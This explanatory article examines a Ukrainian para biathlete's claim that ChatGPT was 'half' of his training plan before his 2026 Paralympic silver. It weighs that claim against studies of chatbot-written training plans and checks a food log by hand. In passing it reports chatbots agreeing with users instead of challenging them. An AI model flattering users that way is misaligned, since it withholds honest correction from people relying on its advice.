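# Maksym Murashkovskyi's Paralympic biathlon silver and his use of ChatGPT as a coach

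## The medal, the sport and what Murashkovskyi said about ChatGPT

Maksym Murashkovskyi is a Ukrainian para biathlete who won a silver medal at the Milan-Cortina Winter Paralympics on 8 March 2026, when he was 25. Para biathlon combines cross-country skiing with rifle shooting, for athletes with disabilities, and Murashkovskyi competes among athletes with impaired vision. After the race he told reporters that he had been training for six months with ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, and he called it "half of my training plan". News outlets in several countries repeated the remark within days. Some weeks later OpenAI published five of the requests he had typed, which add a little evidence to his own account, but much less than one would want.

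### The race at Tesero

Murashkovskyi won silver in the men's 12.5 km individual race for vision-impaired athletes, held at the cross-country stadium in Tesero, in northern Italy. Thirteen men from seven nations started. Murashkovskyi and the winner, Dang Hesong of China, both hit all 20 targets. Murashkovskyi finished in 33:41.1 and Dang in 31:31.9, 2 minutes 9.2 seconds faster. Murashkovskyi's teammate Dmytro Suiarko took bronze, ten seconds behind him. *At the Paralympics, Ukrainians won silver and bronze in the biathlon* (Bulin, 2026) lists three more Ukrainians in fourth, fifth and sixth place.

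Reuters got the margin wrong. Its report, which ran in Pakistan as Aaj News' *Ukraine biathlete credits ChatGPT for silver win* (2026), says Dang edged out Murashkovskyi, who "narrowly missed the gold". Two minutes is a wide margin in a race of this length. A missed target costs one minute, so Dang could have missed two and still won by nine seconds. The International Biathlon Union's race report, *China Claims Four Golds on Day Two of Paralympics Milano-Cortina 2026* (2026), also puts the gap at two minutes. Murashkovskyi's hold on second place was narrower. Dang was a surprising winner, a 26-year-old who had never stood on a World Cup podium.

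### How the race works

A vision-impaired skier skis the course with a sighted guide. The German biathlete Leonie Maria Walter, who won a bronze medal at the same Games, described the arrangement to Faulkner (2026) in *Milano Cortina 2026*. Her guide skis ahead, looks back and gives commands into a microphone, which she hears from a speaker on his back. On the descents she holds his pole, which gives her a better feel for the direction. They train together five or six times a week and had raced together for three years. Skier and guide count as a team, and the guide receives a medal too.

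At the range, the guide leads the skier to the shooting mat and then stops giving directions, because the skier aims by ear. The athlete lies down with an electronic rifle that has an infrared camera instead of a sight, and puts on headphones. The tone rises as the aim gets closer to the centre of the target. The targets are 10 metres away and, according to IBU's *Para Biathlon*, measure 21 mm, compared with 13 mm for sitting and standing athletes. The rifles stay at the mats and all the vision-impaired athletes share them, so nobody skis with one or brings a better one from home. The hard part is picking out the tone with a racing pulse in a stadium full of loudspeakers and spectators, so Walter's team plays background noise at different volumes during shooting practice.

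The individual race consists of five laps of 2.5 km, with a stop at the range after each of the first four. Athletes shoot at five targets at each stop, for a total of 20 shots. Each miss adds a minute to the athlete's time, according to IBU's *About Para Biathlon*. In other formats, an athlete who misses skis a short penalty loop instead.

Some vision-impaired athletes see nothing and others see a fair amount, so the sport divides them into three classes. Paralympics Australia's *PA Para Biathlon Information Sheet 2025* (2025) defines these classes by logMAR, a measure of sharpness of sight. A score of 0 is normal vision, and each full point means a person needs detail ten times as large to make it out.

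- **NS1** is for athletes with no light perception, or with light perception but no sharpness of sight that anyone can measure. They race in blacked-out goggles.
- **NS2** covers 2.3 to 3.5 on the scale. At 2.3, an object has to be about 200 times as large as a person with normal sight would need.
- **NS3** covers 0.9 to 2.2, roughly 8 to 160 times as large, and also takes in some athletes with sharper sight but a restricted field of view.

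Murashkovskyi is in NS3, the class with the most sight. To even out the classes, officials multiply each skier's time by a percentage, the factor. A results sheet from a World Cup in Poland six weeks before the Games, IBU's *Vision Impaired Men Sprint Pursuit Qualification* (2026), shows factors of 88% for NS1, 97% for NS2 and 100% for NS3, and the Tesero results come out right with the same figures. Dang, who is in NS2, took 32:30.4 by the clock:

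32:30.4 = 1,950.4 seconds

1,950.4 × 0.97 = 1,891.9 seconds = 31:31.9

Dang had no misses, so that was the final result. Murashkovskyi's factor was 100%, which left his time unchanged. Dang's factor took 58.5 seconds off his time, but his actual time was 70.7 seconds faster than Murashkovskyi's, so he would have beaten him without it.

Officials add the penalty minutes after applying the factor, so each miss adds a full minute to a skier's result, whatever the class. Oleksandr Kazik of Ukraine, in class NS1, had a time of 35:04.3 and missed four targets. The factor reduced his time to 30:51.8, and the four penalty minutes raised it to 34:51.8, which put him fifth. If officials had added the minutes before applying the factor, each of his misses would have added about 53 seconds.

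### The skier and his guide

Murashkovskyi grew up in Ukraine with limited vision and did not ski seriously until he was a teenager. According to OpenAI's *A pro cross-country skier shares his chats*, the newsletter issue that contains his five requests, a physical education teacher at his boarding school noticed his ability and put him in touch with a coach. He trained every day after school with the coach of the Deaflympic team, the team for deaf athletes, and later earned a degree in pharmaceutical biotechnology. He is now a full-time athlete. The 2026 Games were his first Winter Paralympics, but he had been a strong international competitor for some years. At the 2023 world championships in Östersund, Sweden, he won bronze in the 12.5 km individual, the event in which he took silver at Tesero.

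His degree gave him some scientific training to bring to questions of food and physiology, so he could presumably recognise at least some of the chatbot's bad answers. The war also bears on how he used it. He lives in Kyiv, where drone and missile attacks can keep him awake, and mostly trains at the national para sports base in western Ukraine because it feels safer, though his coach is not always there with him.

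Murashkovskyi's guide, Vitaliy Trush, is a former international biathlete four years older than him. Trush won a relay silver at the 2015 youth world championships, raced at the senior world championships in 2019 and gave up international competition in 2022 before turning to guiding. Murashkovskyi followed him on every lap at Tesero, and any account of his preparation that mentions only the chatbot leaves out a good deal of expertise.

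### What he told reporters

Reuters quotes Murashkovskyi as saying that he had trained with ChatGPT for the previous six months. That puts the start in about September 2025. Beyond tactics, he said, it was "half of my training plan, motivation, et cetera", and therefore "a huge volume of all of my training". He had used it "as a psychologist, coach and, sometimes, as a doctor", and he expected AI to take over part of the work of human coaches in time. Fox News (2026) also reported that he mentioned medals from a World Cup in January, one of them gold, and said he could give "great credit to ChatGPT".

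Sam Joseph reported the same statement for the sports site The Athletic, and *Paralympian Credits 'Revolutionary' ChatGPT for Silver Medal Win After 6-Month Training Plan* (Zucker, 2026) quoted him on the American site Bleacher Report. The wording is practically identical to that in the Reuters report, so the coverage goes back to one set of remarks. The number of outlets that printed them does not make them better supported.

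The "half" that people remember is Murashkovskyi's impression, given while he was talking to reporters about a medal. He gave no count of sessions, hours or decisions, and it is unclear what the figure is half of. ChatGPT may have written every second workout. He and his coach may have settled the outline of the season and used the chatbot to fill in the days. Or he may have relied on it in the weeks when his coach was elsewhere and hardly at all otherwise. All three readings fit what he said, but they would mean very different amounts of coaching.

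The wording of the quotation also differs between outlets. In *Ukrainian Paralympian wins medal after training with ChatGPT*, the Ukrainian news site NV quotes Murashkovskyi as saying that ChatGPT "helped with half of my training plan and motivation". This is a weaker claim than saying ChatGPT was half of the plan, because a coach could have written the entire plan and Murashkovskyi could have discussed half of it with the chatbot. NV's wording also applies "half" to motivation, which the Reuters version lists separately. The direct quotation in Reuters and The Athletic is probably closer to what he said, but it is no clearer about what he meant.

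According to NV, Murashkovskyi said he also uses AI for studying, languages, and chemistry and biology projects. He was already in the habit of asking a chatbot things, which makes the claim of heavy use easier to believe.

### The newsletter

The second body of evidence, the newsletter issue, is far more specific. It contains five prompts, or requests typed into a chatbot, each followed by Murashkovskyi's comment on why the exchange was valuable. In one he asks for a way to prepare for two lesser competitions and then the Paralympics. In another he sends a screenshot from his sports watch and asks what he did well or badly in the session and how to adjust the next few days. The other three are about the calories and nutrients in his food, a seven-day training plan built around the facilities at his base, and a plan for the 24 hours around a 12.5 km race.

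OpenAI publishes the newsletter, *ChatGPT for Pros*, although its copyright line names the ChatGPT Pro Community. Reletter's *ChatGPT for Pros*, an entry in a newsletter directory, lists Mamie Rheingold, described as "Community at OpenAI", among the newsletter's authors, and the writers call the company's products "our" models. The previous issue, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Pros* (2026), includes a social media post from 21 April 2026, so the issue on Murashkovskyi came out after that date, at least six weeks after the race, and was online by the middle of May.

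OpenAI has an interest in the story because it sells ChatGPT Pro, a paid subscription, and the newsletter exists to show subscribers what they might do with it. Other issues feature a racing driver, a monk and a broccoli farmer. Its writers look for people who "push the edges of what's possible", and a form on the company's website, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pro*, asks subscribers for chats "that have been particularly useful to you". Each of Murashkovskyi's prompts is followed by the question "Why was this chat valuable?" If ChatGPT ever gave him a bad training week or a wrong calorie count, the newsletter is unlikely to mention it.

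None of that makes the prompts false, and in one respect they are better evidence than the remarks at Tesero. They are requests about particular days and problems, whereas his comments, like the remarks, come from after the Games, when he knew how the season had ended. People who have just won something tend to think well of whatever they did beforehand. The prompts also help a little in working out what he meant by "half". Murashkovskyi says that when he first asked for a weekly plan, he was at the base in western Ukraine without his coach, so in that case at least he was using the chatbot in place of an absent coach. He also says that he chatted with it "almost every day" and that it sometimes revised his plan step by step, lowering the intensity when he needed to recover. That is heavy use, but it doesn't establish a fraction.

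OpenAI published five of Murashkovskyi's prompts but none of ChatGPT's answers. He asked where he had overdone the intensity, for example, but readers can't tell what ChatGPT answered, whether it was right or whether he acted on it. He says only that he takes notes and tries to remember the advice in the next session. The prompts are translated from Ukrainian, and OpenAI does not indicate how much it edited them. He chatted with ChatGPT almost every day for six months, which would make well over a hundred conversations, and he and OpenAI chose which five to show.

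The five prompts don't cover every use of ChatGPT he described to reporters. He said he had used it as a psychologist, but he doesn't ask for encouragement or help with nerves in any of them. The closest is the request for a race-day plan, which he found "mentally grounding". None of the prompts is a medical question either, unless calorie counting qualifies. The only evidence for these two uses is one sentence he said after the race.

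### The chatbot behind the advice

ChatGPT is a general-purpose product that OpenAI did not design for coaching. Its replies come from a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce written answers. Users can also attach files, and Murashkovskyi sent it a race calendar, a screenshot and photographs of food labels. It relied on what he supplied for anything specific to him, and none of the five prompts showed him skiing or shooting.

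ChatGPT's standard model changed during the six months he used it. When he started, in about September 2025, it was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August. GPT-5.1 followed in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Paying users could also choose between a version that answers at once and a slower one that works through a problem before replying, and the two can differ a good deal on a task like planning a training week. Murashkovskyi has not said publicly which he used. OpenAI describes him as a Pro subscriber at the time of the interview, but he may have been on a cheaper plan for some or all of the season. Tests of how well chatbots coach usually examine one model at one date, so even a good test can give only a rough idea of the advice he received.

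## Planning the season, the week and the next day's training

Three of the five requests that OpenAI published are about training: one for the season, one for a week and one for the days after a single session. A coach has to plan these together, because the purpose of a week depends on its place in the season, and that purpose determines what a tired athlete can leave out. Since ChatGPT's replies are not available, the best evidence on the quality of such advice comes from researchers who asked chatbots for similar plans.

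### Two B races and the Paralympics

For the season plan, Murashkovskyi attached his race calendar and gave the Paralympics "priority A" and two other competitions, Finsterau in Germany and the World Cup in Poland, "priority B". An A race is the one an athlete wants to peak for, and B races are less important ones on the way. He asked what to train before the B races "so as not to burn out", how to taper and recover between the three trips, and which two or three things to monitor. A coach would recognise these as the right questions, but he didn't include in the request how much he had been training or how his earlier build-ups had gone. ChatGPT may have had those details from other conversations.

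Coaches answer such questions with periodisation, which means dividing the season into blocks with different purposes. *The role of artificial intelligence in sports training* (Puce, Żmijewski and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT on swimming plans, describes a common sequence. Athletes first build an aerobic base, the capacity to keep working for a long time. They then train less in total but do more of it near race effort, and finish with a taper, a planned cut in training that lets fatigue fade while fitness stays. A skier's year fits this outline, with months of training on foot and on roller skis before the snow comes. B races go inside the blocks. The athlete might take two or three light days beforehand, race, recover and resume training, because a full taper before every competition would use up too many weeks.

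A 2007 meta-analysis by Laurent Bosquet and colleagues pooled 27 studies of tapering in competitive athletes, mostly swimmers, runners and cyclists. Performance improved most when athletes tapered for about two weeks, cutting the amount of training by 41 to 60% without changing its intensity or the number of sessions. Iñigo Mujika and Sabino Padilla had earlier estimated that a taper usually improves performance by about 3%, with a range of 0.5 to 6%. For Murashkovskyi's time at Tesero, 3% is about a minute and 0.5% is ten seconds, which was his margin over Suiarko. His rivals presumably tapered too, so a good taper mostly keeps an athlete from falling behind.

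A simple model explains why two weeks is about right. Each session adds to both fitness and fatigue, and the two then shrink at different speeds. In the version that Morton, Fitz-Clarke and Banister published in 1990, typical time constants are 45 days for fitness and 15 days for fatigue. After 14 days without any training:

fitness left = e^(−14/45) = 73%

fatigue left = e^(−14/15) = 39%

A tapering athlete keeps training and so loses less fitness than that. The constants vary a lot between people, and a coach learns roughly what they are for an athlete by watching how the athlete responds to several tapers.

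The event in Poland was six weeks before the Games. A coach might use the first of those weeks for recovery, the next three for hard training and the last two for the taper. This schedule is only an illustration, since Murashkovskyi's actual training blocks are unpublished.

In 2023, ChatGPT could write a plan with phases like these, but it would include them whether or not they suited the request. *ChatGPT Generated Training Plans for Runners are not Rated Optimal* (Düking, Sperlich and colleagues, 2024) covers three six-week running plans that ChatGPT wrote on 23 May 2023, using the model GPT-3.5. Ten experienced coaches rated the plans from 1 to 5 on 22 criteria. The least detailed request was a single sentence with no information about the runner. ChatGPT responded with base building, strength building and a taper, in which the distance fell from 20 miles to 8 in the last week, before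 a Saturday marked "Race or Rest". The 60% cut is within the range that the research supports, but the researchers had not mentioned a race in their request.

The second request described a 20-year-old man who ran 8 km twice a week and owned a smartwatch. The third added his heart rate, his health, a target of 3 to 5% improvement and the equipment he could use for tests. The coaches' median mark for the whole plan rose from 2 to 3 to 4, and the number of criteria with a median below 3 fell from 19 to 11 to 1. Some of that gain may have come from follow-up questions, which the researchers asked ChatGPT about the third plan but not the first. The one criterion still below 3 was the increase in training volume, which some coaches said was too fast. The coaches' agreement on the third plan was no better than chance, so its overall mark of 4 is not very reliable.

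*Artificial intelligence in sport* (Washif, Pagaduan and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for strength training. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 12-week programmes for imaginary 20-year-olds and compared the answers with textbook guidelines. The programmes had three four-week phases with different aims, such as muscle growth and then strength. GPT-4 also varied the load by experience, with up to 90% of a person's one-lift maximum for intermediate lifters and 95% for advanced ones. The researchers thought the programmes could serve as drafts for an expert to adjust.

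Murashkovskyi could have found the outline of a season in a textbook, and early chatbots could already produce one. He needed it fitted to his own calendar, and he says ChatGPT turned that calendar into "a strategic plan". How good the plan was depends on the details of each week.

### Seven days at Sianky

Murashkovskyi asked ChatGPT for a weekly plan while he was at the Western Rehabilitation and Sport Center in Sianky, in the Lviv region, and his coach was elsewhere. He listed a gym, a swimming pool, roller skiing, running trails, ski-pole imitation (moving uphill on foot with poles), an exercise machine and a stationary bike. He wanted two sessions a day where that made sense, one or two key sessions in the week, rest days, and advice on how to spread the intensity and volume.

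A coach usually schedules the hard sessions first, because they need the most recovery, and fits the rest around them. The exercise scientist Stephen Seiler found that successful endurance athletes do about 80% of their sessions at an easy effort. Heart-rate zones help athletes keep easy sessions distinct from hard ones. On a scale that Norwegian skiers use, zones 1 and 2 reach up to 82% of maximum heart rate, zone 3 up to 87% and zone 4 up to 92%, with zone 5 above that. A skier with a maximum of 190 beats a minute would stay below about 156 on an easy day. Many athletes drift into zone 3 on easy days and are then too tired for their hard sessions.

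Coaches also want a figure for how demanding a session was for the athlete. The American physiologist Carl Foster introduced the simplest one, a training load equal to the session's length in minutes multiplied by the athlete's own rating of the effort from 0 to 10. A 90-minute session rated 3 has a load of 270. The week below is an example for an imaginary skier with facilities like those at Sianky and is not based on Murashkovskyi's real plan.

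| Day | Morning | Afternoon | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Easy roller skiing, 90 min × 3 | Strength, 60 min × 5 | 570 |
| Tuesday | Roller-ski intervals, 80 min × 7 | Easy run, 45 min × 2 | 650 |
| Wednesday | Easy cycling, 70 min × 3 | Easy swim, 50 min × 2 | 310 |
| Thursday | Rest | Rest | 0 |
| Friday | Roller skiing at threshold, 75 min × 6 | Strength, 60 min × 5 | 750 |
| Saturday | Long easy session, 150 min × 3 | Rest | 450 |
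| Sunday | Easy roller skiing, 90 min × 3 | Rest | 270 |
| Week | | 770 min in all | 3,000 |

Threshold is the effort just below the point where fatigue starts to build up quickly. Two of the eight endurance sessions are hard, so 75% are easy, which is close to Seiler's figure. The hard share is much smaller when measured by time. If the skier does five six-minute intervals on Tuesday and four ten-minute intervals on Friday, hard work takes up 70 of the 650 endurance minutes, or about 11%. It is therefore worth checking whether a chatbot's description of a week as "80/20" refers to sessions or minutes.

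For a two-week taper, the same skier keeps both hard sessions and shortens everything. Training time drops from 770 minutes to 500 in the first week and 310 in the second, an average cut of 47%. The sums below add up the intervals, the threshold session, one short strength session in the first week only, and the easy training:

First week: 60 × 7 + 55 × 6 + 40 × 5 + 345 × 3 = 1,985

Second week: 45 × 7 + 40 × 6 + 225 × 3 = 1,230

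The skier still trains nine times in the first week and eight in the second, compared with ten in a normal week. Cancelling the intervals and keeping the long easy sessions could also reduce training to 310 minutes, but that would go against Bosquet's findings. The first thing to check in a chatbot's taper is therefore whether it keeps the fast work.

Puce and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a task very like the one at Sianky, planning a week's training for serious athletes. They gave it one detailed request for distance swimmers and another for sprinters. 23 Italian coaches and 36 competitive swimmers, aged 16 to 23, rated both plans from 1 to 5. The distance plan had ten sessions over six days and 62.1 km of swimming, about 81% of it easy, which is the split an endurance coach would expect. It averaged 3.6 from the coaches and 2.8 from the swimmers. The sprint plan averaged 3.7 from the coaches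 and 3.1 from the swimmers.

Those averages combine very high and very low marks. The coaches gave the distance plan between 4.3 and 4.9 in every zone for matching heart rate to the purpose of each session. They gave it 1.3 for how it structured the session meant to raise maximal oxygen uptake, the top rate at which the body can use oxygen, and every swimmer gave it 1, the lowest mark available. GPT-4 had prescribed twelve repeats of 300 m with a minute's rest, a total of 3,600 m of fast swimming, where the coaches wanted 1,200 to 1,600 m in shorter pieces. It also scheduled two weekly sessions of a particularly exhausting kind where they wanted one. It gave sprinters a single session of very short sprints, which the coaches would have scheduled almost daily. The requests had already described the purpose, frequency, volume and intensity of work in each zone, so the high marks for intensity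 may partly reflect GPT-4 following instructions.

No coach or swimmer accepted the plans unchanged. Fifteen coaches said they would support using them after slight changes, and the other eight only after significant ones. Among the swimmers, ten wanted slight changes, 17 wanted significant ones and nine rejected the plans.

In skiing, an equivalent mistake would be a sensible-looking week with a Tuesday session twice as long as it should be. An inexperienced athlete would have trouble spotting it because the rest of the week looks right. Murashkovskyi, who has years of endurance training, could probably notice it. *Wearable Biosensing and Machine Learning for Data-Driven Training and Coaching Support*, a 2026 review, says more generally that people still need knowledge of the field to apply such guidance safely. The athlete's level also seems to matter. According to UltraRunning's *Should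 You Use AI for Your Training Plan*, coaches in another study largely accepted ChatGPT's programme for a beginner but judged those for intermediate and advanced runners "more incorrect than correct". However, the worst faults were in race strategy, hydration and supplements, not the training sessions.

In *Acceptance and trust in AI-generated exercise plans among recreational athletes*, all six interviewees thought an AI plan for a first half-marathon suited the runner better than one by an expert running coach, because it was simpler. One of them called it "a general average of many plans you would find on the internet". An average plan may suit a beginner, but an elite skier is far from average. The amount of detail the user supplies also makes a large difference. In *More details, less variability?*, 11 experts rated eight plans from GPT-4o, and detailed requests produced better and more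 consistent plans than simple ones. Liu, Huang and Shen (2026) found the same pattern in a review of 64 studies, *Is generative artificial intelligence catalyzing a paradigmatic transformation in sport science?*.

Evidence on whether chatbots produce consistent training plans is mixed. Havers, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility and quality of hypertrophy-related training plans*, found that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini produced plans of similar quality when given the same request repeatedly. In *Physiological relevance and generation-level stability*, by Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), experts rated warm-up and cool-down plans for a swimmer from four chatbots. ChatGPT's were rated best but varied more from one run to the next. These findings are compatible, because two different sessions can be rated equally good. An athlete who asks for a new plan every week needs it to follow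 on from the last one, and a test of single plans can't show whether it would.

Murashkovskyi's request contained about as much information as Düking's second request, perhaps slightly more. It covered his sport, his location, his equipment and what he wanted in the plan. He didn't give his usual weekly training hours, his heart-rate zones, the previous week's training or the date of his next race. A plan that would suit any other athlete at Sianky equally well is generic, even if it incorporates the pool and the bike well.

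The guide is a bigger problem. Murashkovskyi wrote that he works with one, but not whether Trush was at the base. Hard roller skiing needs a guide who is fresh enough to stay in front and can give directions at speed, whereas a vision-impaired skier can use a stationary bike alone. A coach would therefore schedule fast roller-ski sessions for days when the guide is available, and would consider the guide's fatigue. Leonie Maria Walter trains with her guide five or six times a week, so in a ten-session week she would do four or five sessions without him. Murashkovskyi has some sight and may manage familiar trails on his own, but the "VI" in his request doesn't show that. If ChatGPT's reply included a fast trail run without specifying who would run in front, the plan was suited to a sighted athlete.

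Guides may also have other work to do. Biathlonworld's *Coach, Guide, Ski Technician* describes a Polish guide, Twardowski, who fills all three roles for the skier Błażej Bieńko. Equipment can be scarce too. Eight years ago, Poland had perhaps two rifles for vision-impaired athletes. Murashkovskyi's list of facilities at Sianky includes neither a rifle nor a range, so a chatbot that worked strictly from the list could have given a biathlete a week without shooting, as I did in my imaginary week above.

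Liu and colleagues warn that AI advice may be less accurate for some groups, including para-athletes, because they appear less often in the data that models learn from. They give no measurements of this risk, but it fits Puce and colleagues' explanation that the swimming sets were badly built because chatbots do worst where there is little detailed guidance to learn from. People have written far more about intervals for runners than about planning a week for a skier and a guide.

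### After a session

Murashkovskyi sent the screenshot from his watch with a note saying he had felt "excellent overall", strong and controlled. He still wanted to know where he had overdone the intensity and how to adjust the next two or three days.

Coaches do this all the time. They compare what the athlete did with what the plan called for, decide whether the difference matters and, if it does, take something out of the following days while trying to protect the next key session. Suppose the imaginary skier does Tuesday's intervals too fast. He was meant to stay in zone 4, below 175 beats a minute, but the watch shows 183 and he rates the session 9 instead of 7:

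Planned: 80 × 7 = 560

Done: 80 × 9 = 720, which is 160 too much

The coach drops Wednesday's swim and shortens the ride from 70 minutes at an effort of 3 to 50 minutes at 2. This cuts Wednesday's load from 310 to 100 and brings the week's total to 2,950, close to the original 3,000. Thursday remains a rest day. The skier does Friday's threshold session only if he feels normal in the warm-up and his heart rate is normal for the pace. Otherwise he moves it to Saturday and skips the long session.

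The load is easy to calculate, but the rating of 9 is its least reliable part, because people who enjoy a session tend to underrate how hard it was. If the skier had rated it a 6, the load would have been 480, less than planned, and by the same method he would have had a reason to train more. A coach therefore checks the rating against heart rate and asks about sleep and illness. Sleep is a serious concern for Murashkovskyi because of the air attacks on Kyiv.

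He also didn't say in his message what the session was for, which matters because a heart rate of 165 is fine in an interval but too high on an easy day. And he gave ChatGPT two opposite hints by saying he felt excellent but asking where he had gone too hard. A chatbot inclined to agree with its user might praise the session because he was pleased with it, or find a fault because he had asked for one. It would have been safer to ask, "This was meant to be an easy session; was any of it too hard for that?"

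Screenshots can also cause errors. A watch's summary screen typically shows averages and perhaps a small graph, but an average heart rate of 150 can come from a steady ride or from hard intervals with long rests. A model can also misread the screen, for instance by taking the maximum heart rate for the average. A figure that isn't on the screen, or a comment on intervals the athlete never did, is a clear sign of a misreading. Asking the chatbot to list the numbers it can read before it interprets them takes a few seconds and catches most of these mistakes. Pace is doubtful evidence even when the model reads it correctly, because a skier's speed depends heavily on the slope and the surface.

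Researchers who build language models for this purpose give them much more than one picture. *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (2024) introduced PH-LLM, a model for data from wearable devices, and reported that it reached or came near expert level in assessing sleep and fitness. Each of its fitness cases contained 30 days of sensor data on training load, sleep and health measures, along with demographic details and an expert's analysis. The result is encouraging for the technology in general, but it doesn't carry over to ChatGPT looking at a single session, because a month of data contains much of what a coach needs to know.

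Newer systems include PHIA, which uses software tools to analyze a wearer's data, and WEQA, which adapts its reasoning steps to the question. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026) lists both. It also requires that the advice in the examples such models learn from agree with the person's own records and be traceable to the evidence. An athlete can hold ChatGPT to the same standard. If it recommends two easy days, it should be able to cite the numbers that support them.

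Accumulated fatigue is the hardest thing to judge from a single upload. Three sessions that were each slightly too hard and two short nights may barely show in today's screenshot. ChatGPT can carry details between conversations if the user leaves its memory on, but scattered details are a poor substitute for a training log with a running total. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine*, a July 2026 review, cites a test in which GPT-4's exercise prescriptions did not account for live physiological feedback or what the individual could tolerate.

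Murashkovskyi made up for some of this by messaging ChatGPT almost daily and describing how sessions felt. Pasting in a short table of his training load, hours of sleep and morning heart rate over the previous two weeks would have helped more. If a chatbot comments on each session without ever referring to the week before, it probably doesn't have that history.

### Plans that people trained on

Few researchers have tested whether AI-written training plans make athletes faster, which coaches' approval alone cannot show. Only two of the 64 studies in Liu and colleagues' review were randomised trials, and five more tested programmes or teaching without random assignment. In one of the randomised trials, overweight young adults who followed an eight-week exercise programme from GPT-4 improved their body mass index, heart rate after exercise and muscular endurance. This is weak evidence about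 athletes, however, because people who start out unfit tend to improve on almost any reasonable programme.

*A 10-Week Large Language Model-Generated (LLM) Versus Human-Made Volleyball Training Program* (Pajo, Rabuya and colleagues, 2026) compared two training plans among 43 college players who trained three times a week. Twenty-three followed a plan from GPT-3.5 and 20 followed a human-made one, and the researchers did not assign them at random. The GPT-3.5 group jumped higher and farther off the right leg, but its left-legged and two-legged jumps did not improve significantly. The group with the human-made plan jumped higher off the right leg and off two legs, but its forward jumps did not improve.

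The difference between the plans seems narrow, though neither was much like the work of a coach who knows the players. The researchers took the human-made plan from an earlier study. GPT-3.5 wrote three sessions to repeat throughout the first four weeks, with a general note to raise the intensity gradually. Its prompt was three sentences long and described no individual player.

*The AI coach* compared AI-generated and human-made programmes of bodyweight exercises in 87 untrained students over five weeks. The 43 students on the AI programme improved in flexibility and some kinds of muscular endurance, but the 44 on the human-made one finished with significantly better cardiovascular endurance, which matters more to a skier. Puce and colleagues identify the model as GPT-3.5. Five weeks of beginners' exercises are very different from a Paralympic season, so the result justifies little more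 than caution.

The most impressive figures come from a program for setting training loads, not a chatbot. *Adaptive training load optimization for sprinters via offline reinforcement learning* (2026) compares two squads over 12 weeks. In one, the coach set each sprinter's training load with help from a program trained on past records, using physiological measurements. That squad's 100 m times improved by 0.24 seconds more than the other's, and the researchers recorded no episodes of sustained fatigue in it, against seven in the comparison squad. They warn that they can't separate the program's effect from that of the monitoring, the coaches' decisions or other differences between the squads. Murashkovskyi was attempting something similar with screenshots, but the sprinters had systematic measurements and a coach who made the final decision.

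A planned randomised trial will be a better test of AI coaching. *The Effects of AI-Guided Exercise and a Smart Ring on Arterial Stiffness*, published in August 2026, describes how the trial will compare an AI coach with supervised interval training and measure maximal oxygen uptake. It has no results yet, and its participants will be ordinary smart ring users.

### Older models and the ones he used

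Most of these results come from models that OpenAI had already replaced when Murashkovskyi's season began. Düking and Pajo tested GPT-3.5, Washif tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Puce tested GPT-4. The newest ChatGPT models in Liu and colleagues' review are o3 and o3-mini. Murashkovskyi had GPT-5 and its successors, so the old marks probably underestimate the quality of what he got. Models have improved a great deal since then.

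Newer models should improve most on tasks that call for knowledge and reasoning, such as fitting an interval session to its purpose. They should make mistakes like the twelve repeats of 300 m less often. JMIR, a publisher of digital health research, describes in a feature a 2026 study in which ChatGPT answered six of nine common exercise questions better than certified personal trainers did. JMIR cautions in the same feature that access to fitness knowledge may not amount to coaching.

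A stronger model improves the advice less when it lacks the relevant facts. It couldn't determine from the Sianky request whether Trush was there, or from a watch screenshot how Murashkovskyi had slept. It could respond with questions, and that would be a real improvement on the ChatGPT that Düking tested, which didn't question the runner as a coach would. It is not known whether ChatGPT's replies to Murashkovskyi included any questions.

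There is also some evidence that ChatGPT still tended to agree with users after the change of model. A writer for GearJunkie, an outdoor-equipment site, trained for a first half-marathon with GPT-5. The writer found making the plan almost frighteningly easy and the chatbot very encouraging, but it always confirmed the writer's choices instead of challenging them. This is only one recreational runner's experience, but it matters for the week at Sianky because the coach who might have objected to a bad choice was away.

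## Counting food and asking medical questions

Murashkovskyi didn't track what he ate until he began using ChatGPT. He told OpenAI that he knew from his pharmaceutical studies that he should, but his team has no nutritionist. He weighed his food, photographed the labels and sent the weights and photos to the chatbot, sometimes for every meal over several weeks. ChatGPT gave him daily or weekly totals for calories, protein, fat and carbohydrate. He used them to judge whether he was getting enough protein, to adjust his fat and carbohydrate, and to plan meals.

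OpenAI published one of these food lists. The list includes weights, so anyone can do the sum ChatGPT had to do, which makes this request the easiest of the five to check.

### One list, added up

The table uses typical values from standard food tables and the midpoint of any range Murashkovskyi gave. He wrote that his espresso had "some" milk, which the table counts as 30 g.

| Food | Energy (kcal) | Protein (g) | Fat (g) | Carbohydrate (g) |
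|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry oats, 80 g | 303 | 10.5 | 5.2 | 54.2 |
| Two eggs, 115 g | 164 | 14.5 | 10.9 | 0.8 |
| Walnuts, 20 g | 131 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 2.7 |
| Apple and banana, 60 g each | 84 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 22.0 |
| Avocado, 35 g | 56 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Tomato, cucumber and pepper, 240 g | 49 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 10.4 |
| Wheat crispbread, 12 g | 45 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Milk and 7 g of sugar in the coffee | 43 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
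| Kefir, 1% fat, 100 g | 41 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Total | 916 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 115.0 |

Taking the low or the high end of all his ranges gives about 890 or 950 kcal. There is also a quick check that works on any chatbot's total. Protein and carbohydrate supply about 4 kcal per gram and fat about 9:

38 × 4 + 37 × 9 + 115 × 4 = 945 kcal

That is slightly above 916 because the carbohydrate includes nearly 20 g of fibre, which yields less energy. If a chatbot's calorie total differs by several hundred from the total calculated from its grams, it has made a mistake.

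Murashkovskyi's weight isn't public, so suppose a 70 kg skier who trains 110 minutes a day, the average of the example week in the previous section. His body uses about 1,700 kcal a day at rest. Ordinary daily activity raises that by roughly half, and each minute of training adds perhaps 9 kcal:

1,700 × 1.5 + 110 × 9 = 3,540 kcal

This is a cautious estimate for an elite skier. In a 1994 study of elite cross-country skiers in pre-season training, Sjödin and colleagues measured an average of about 7,200 kcal a day in the four men.

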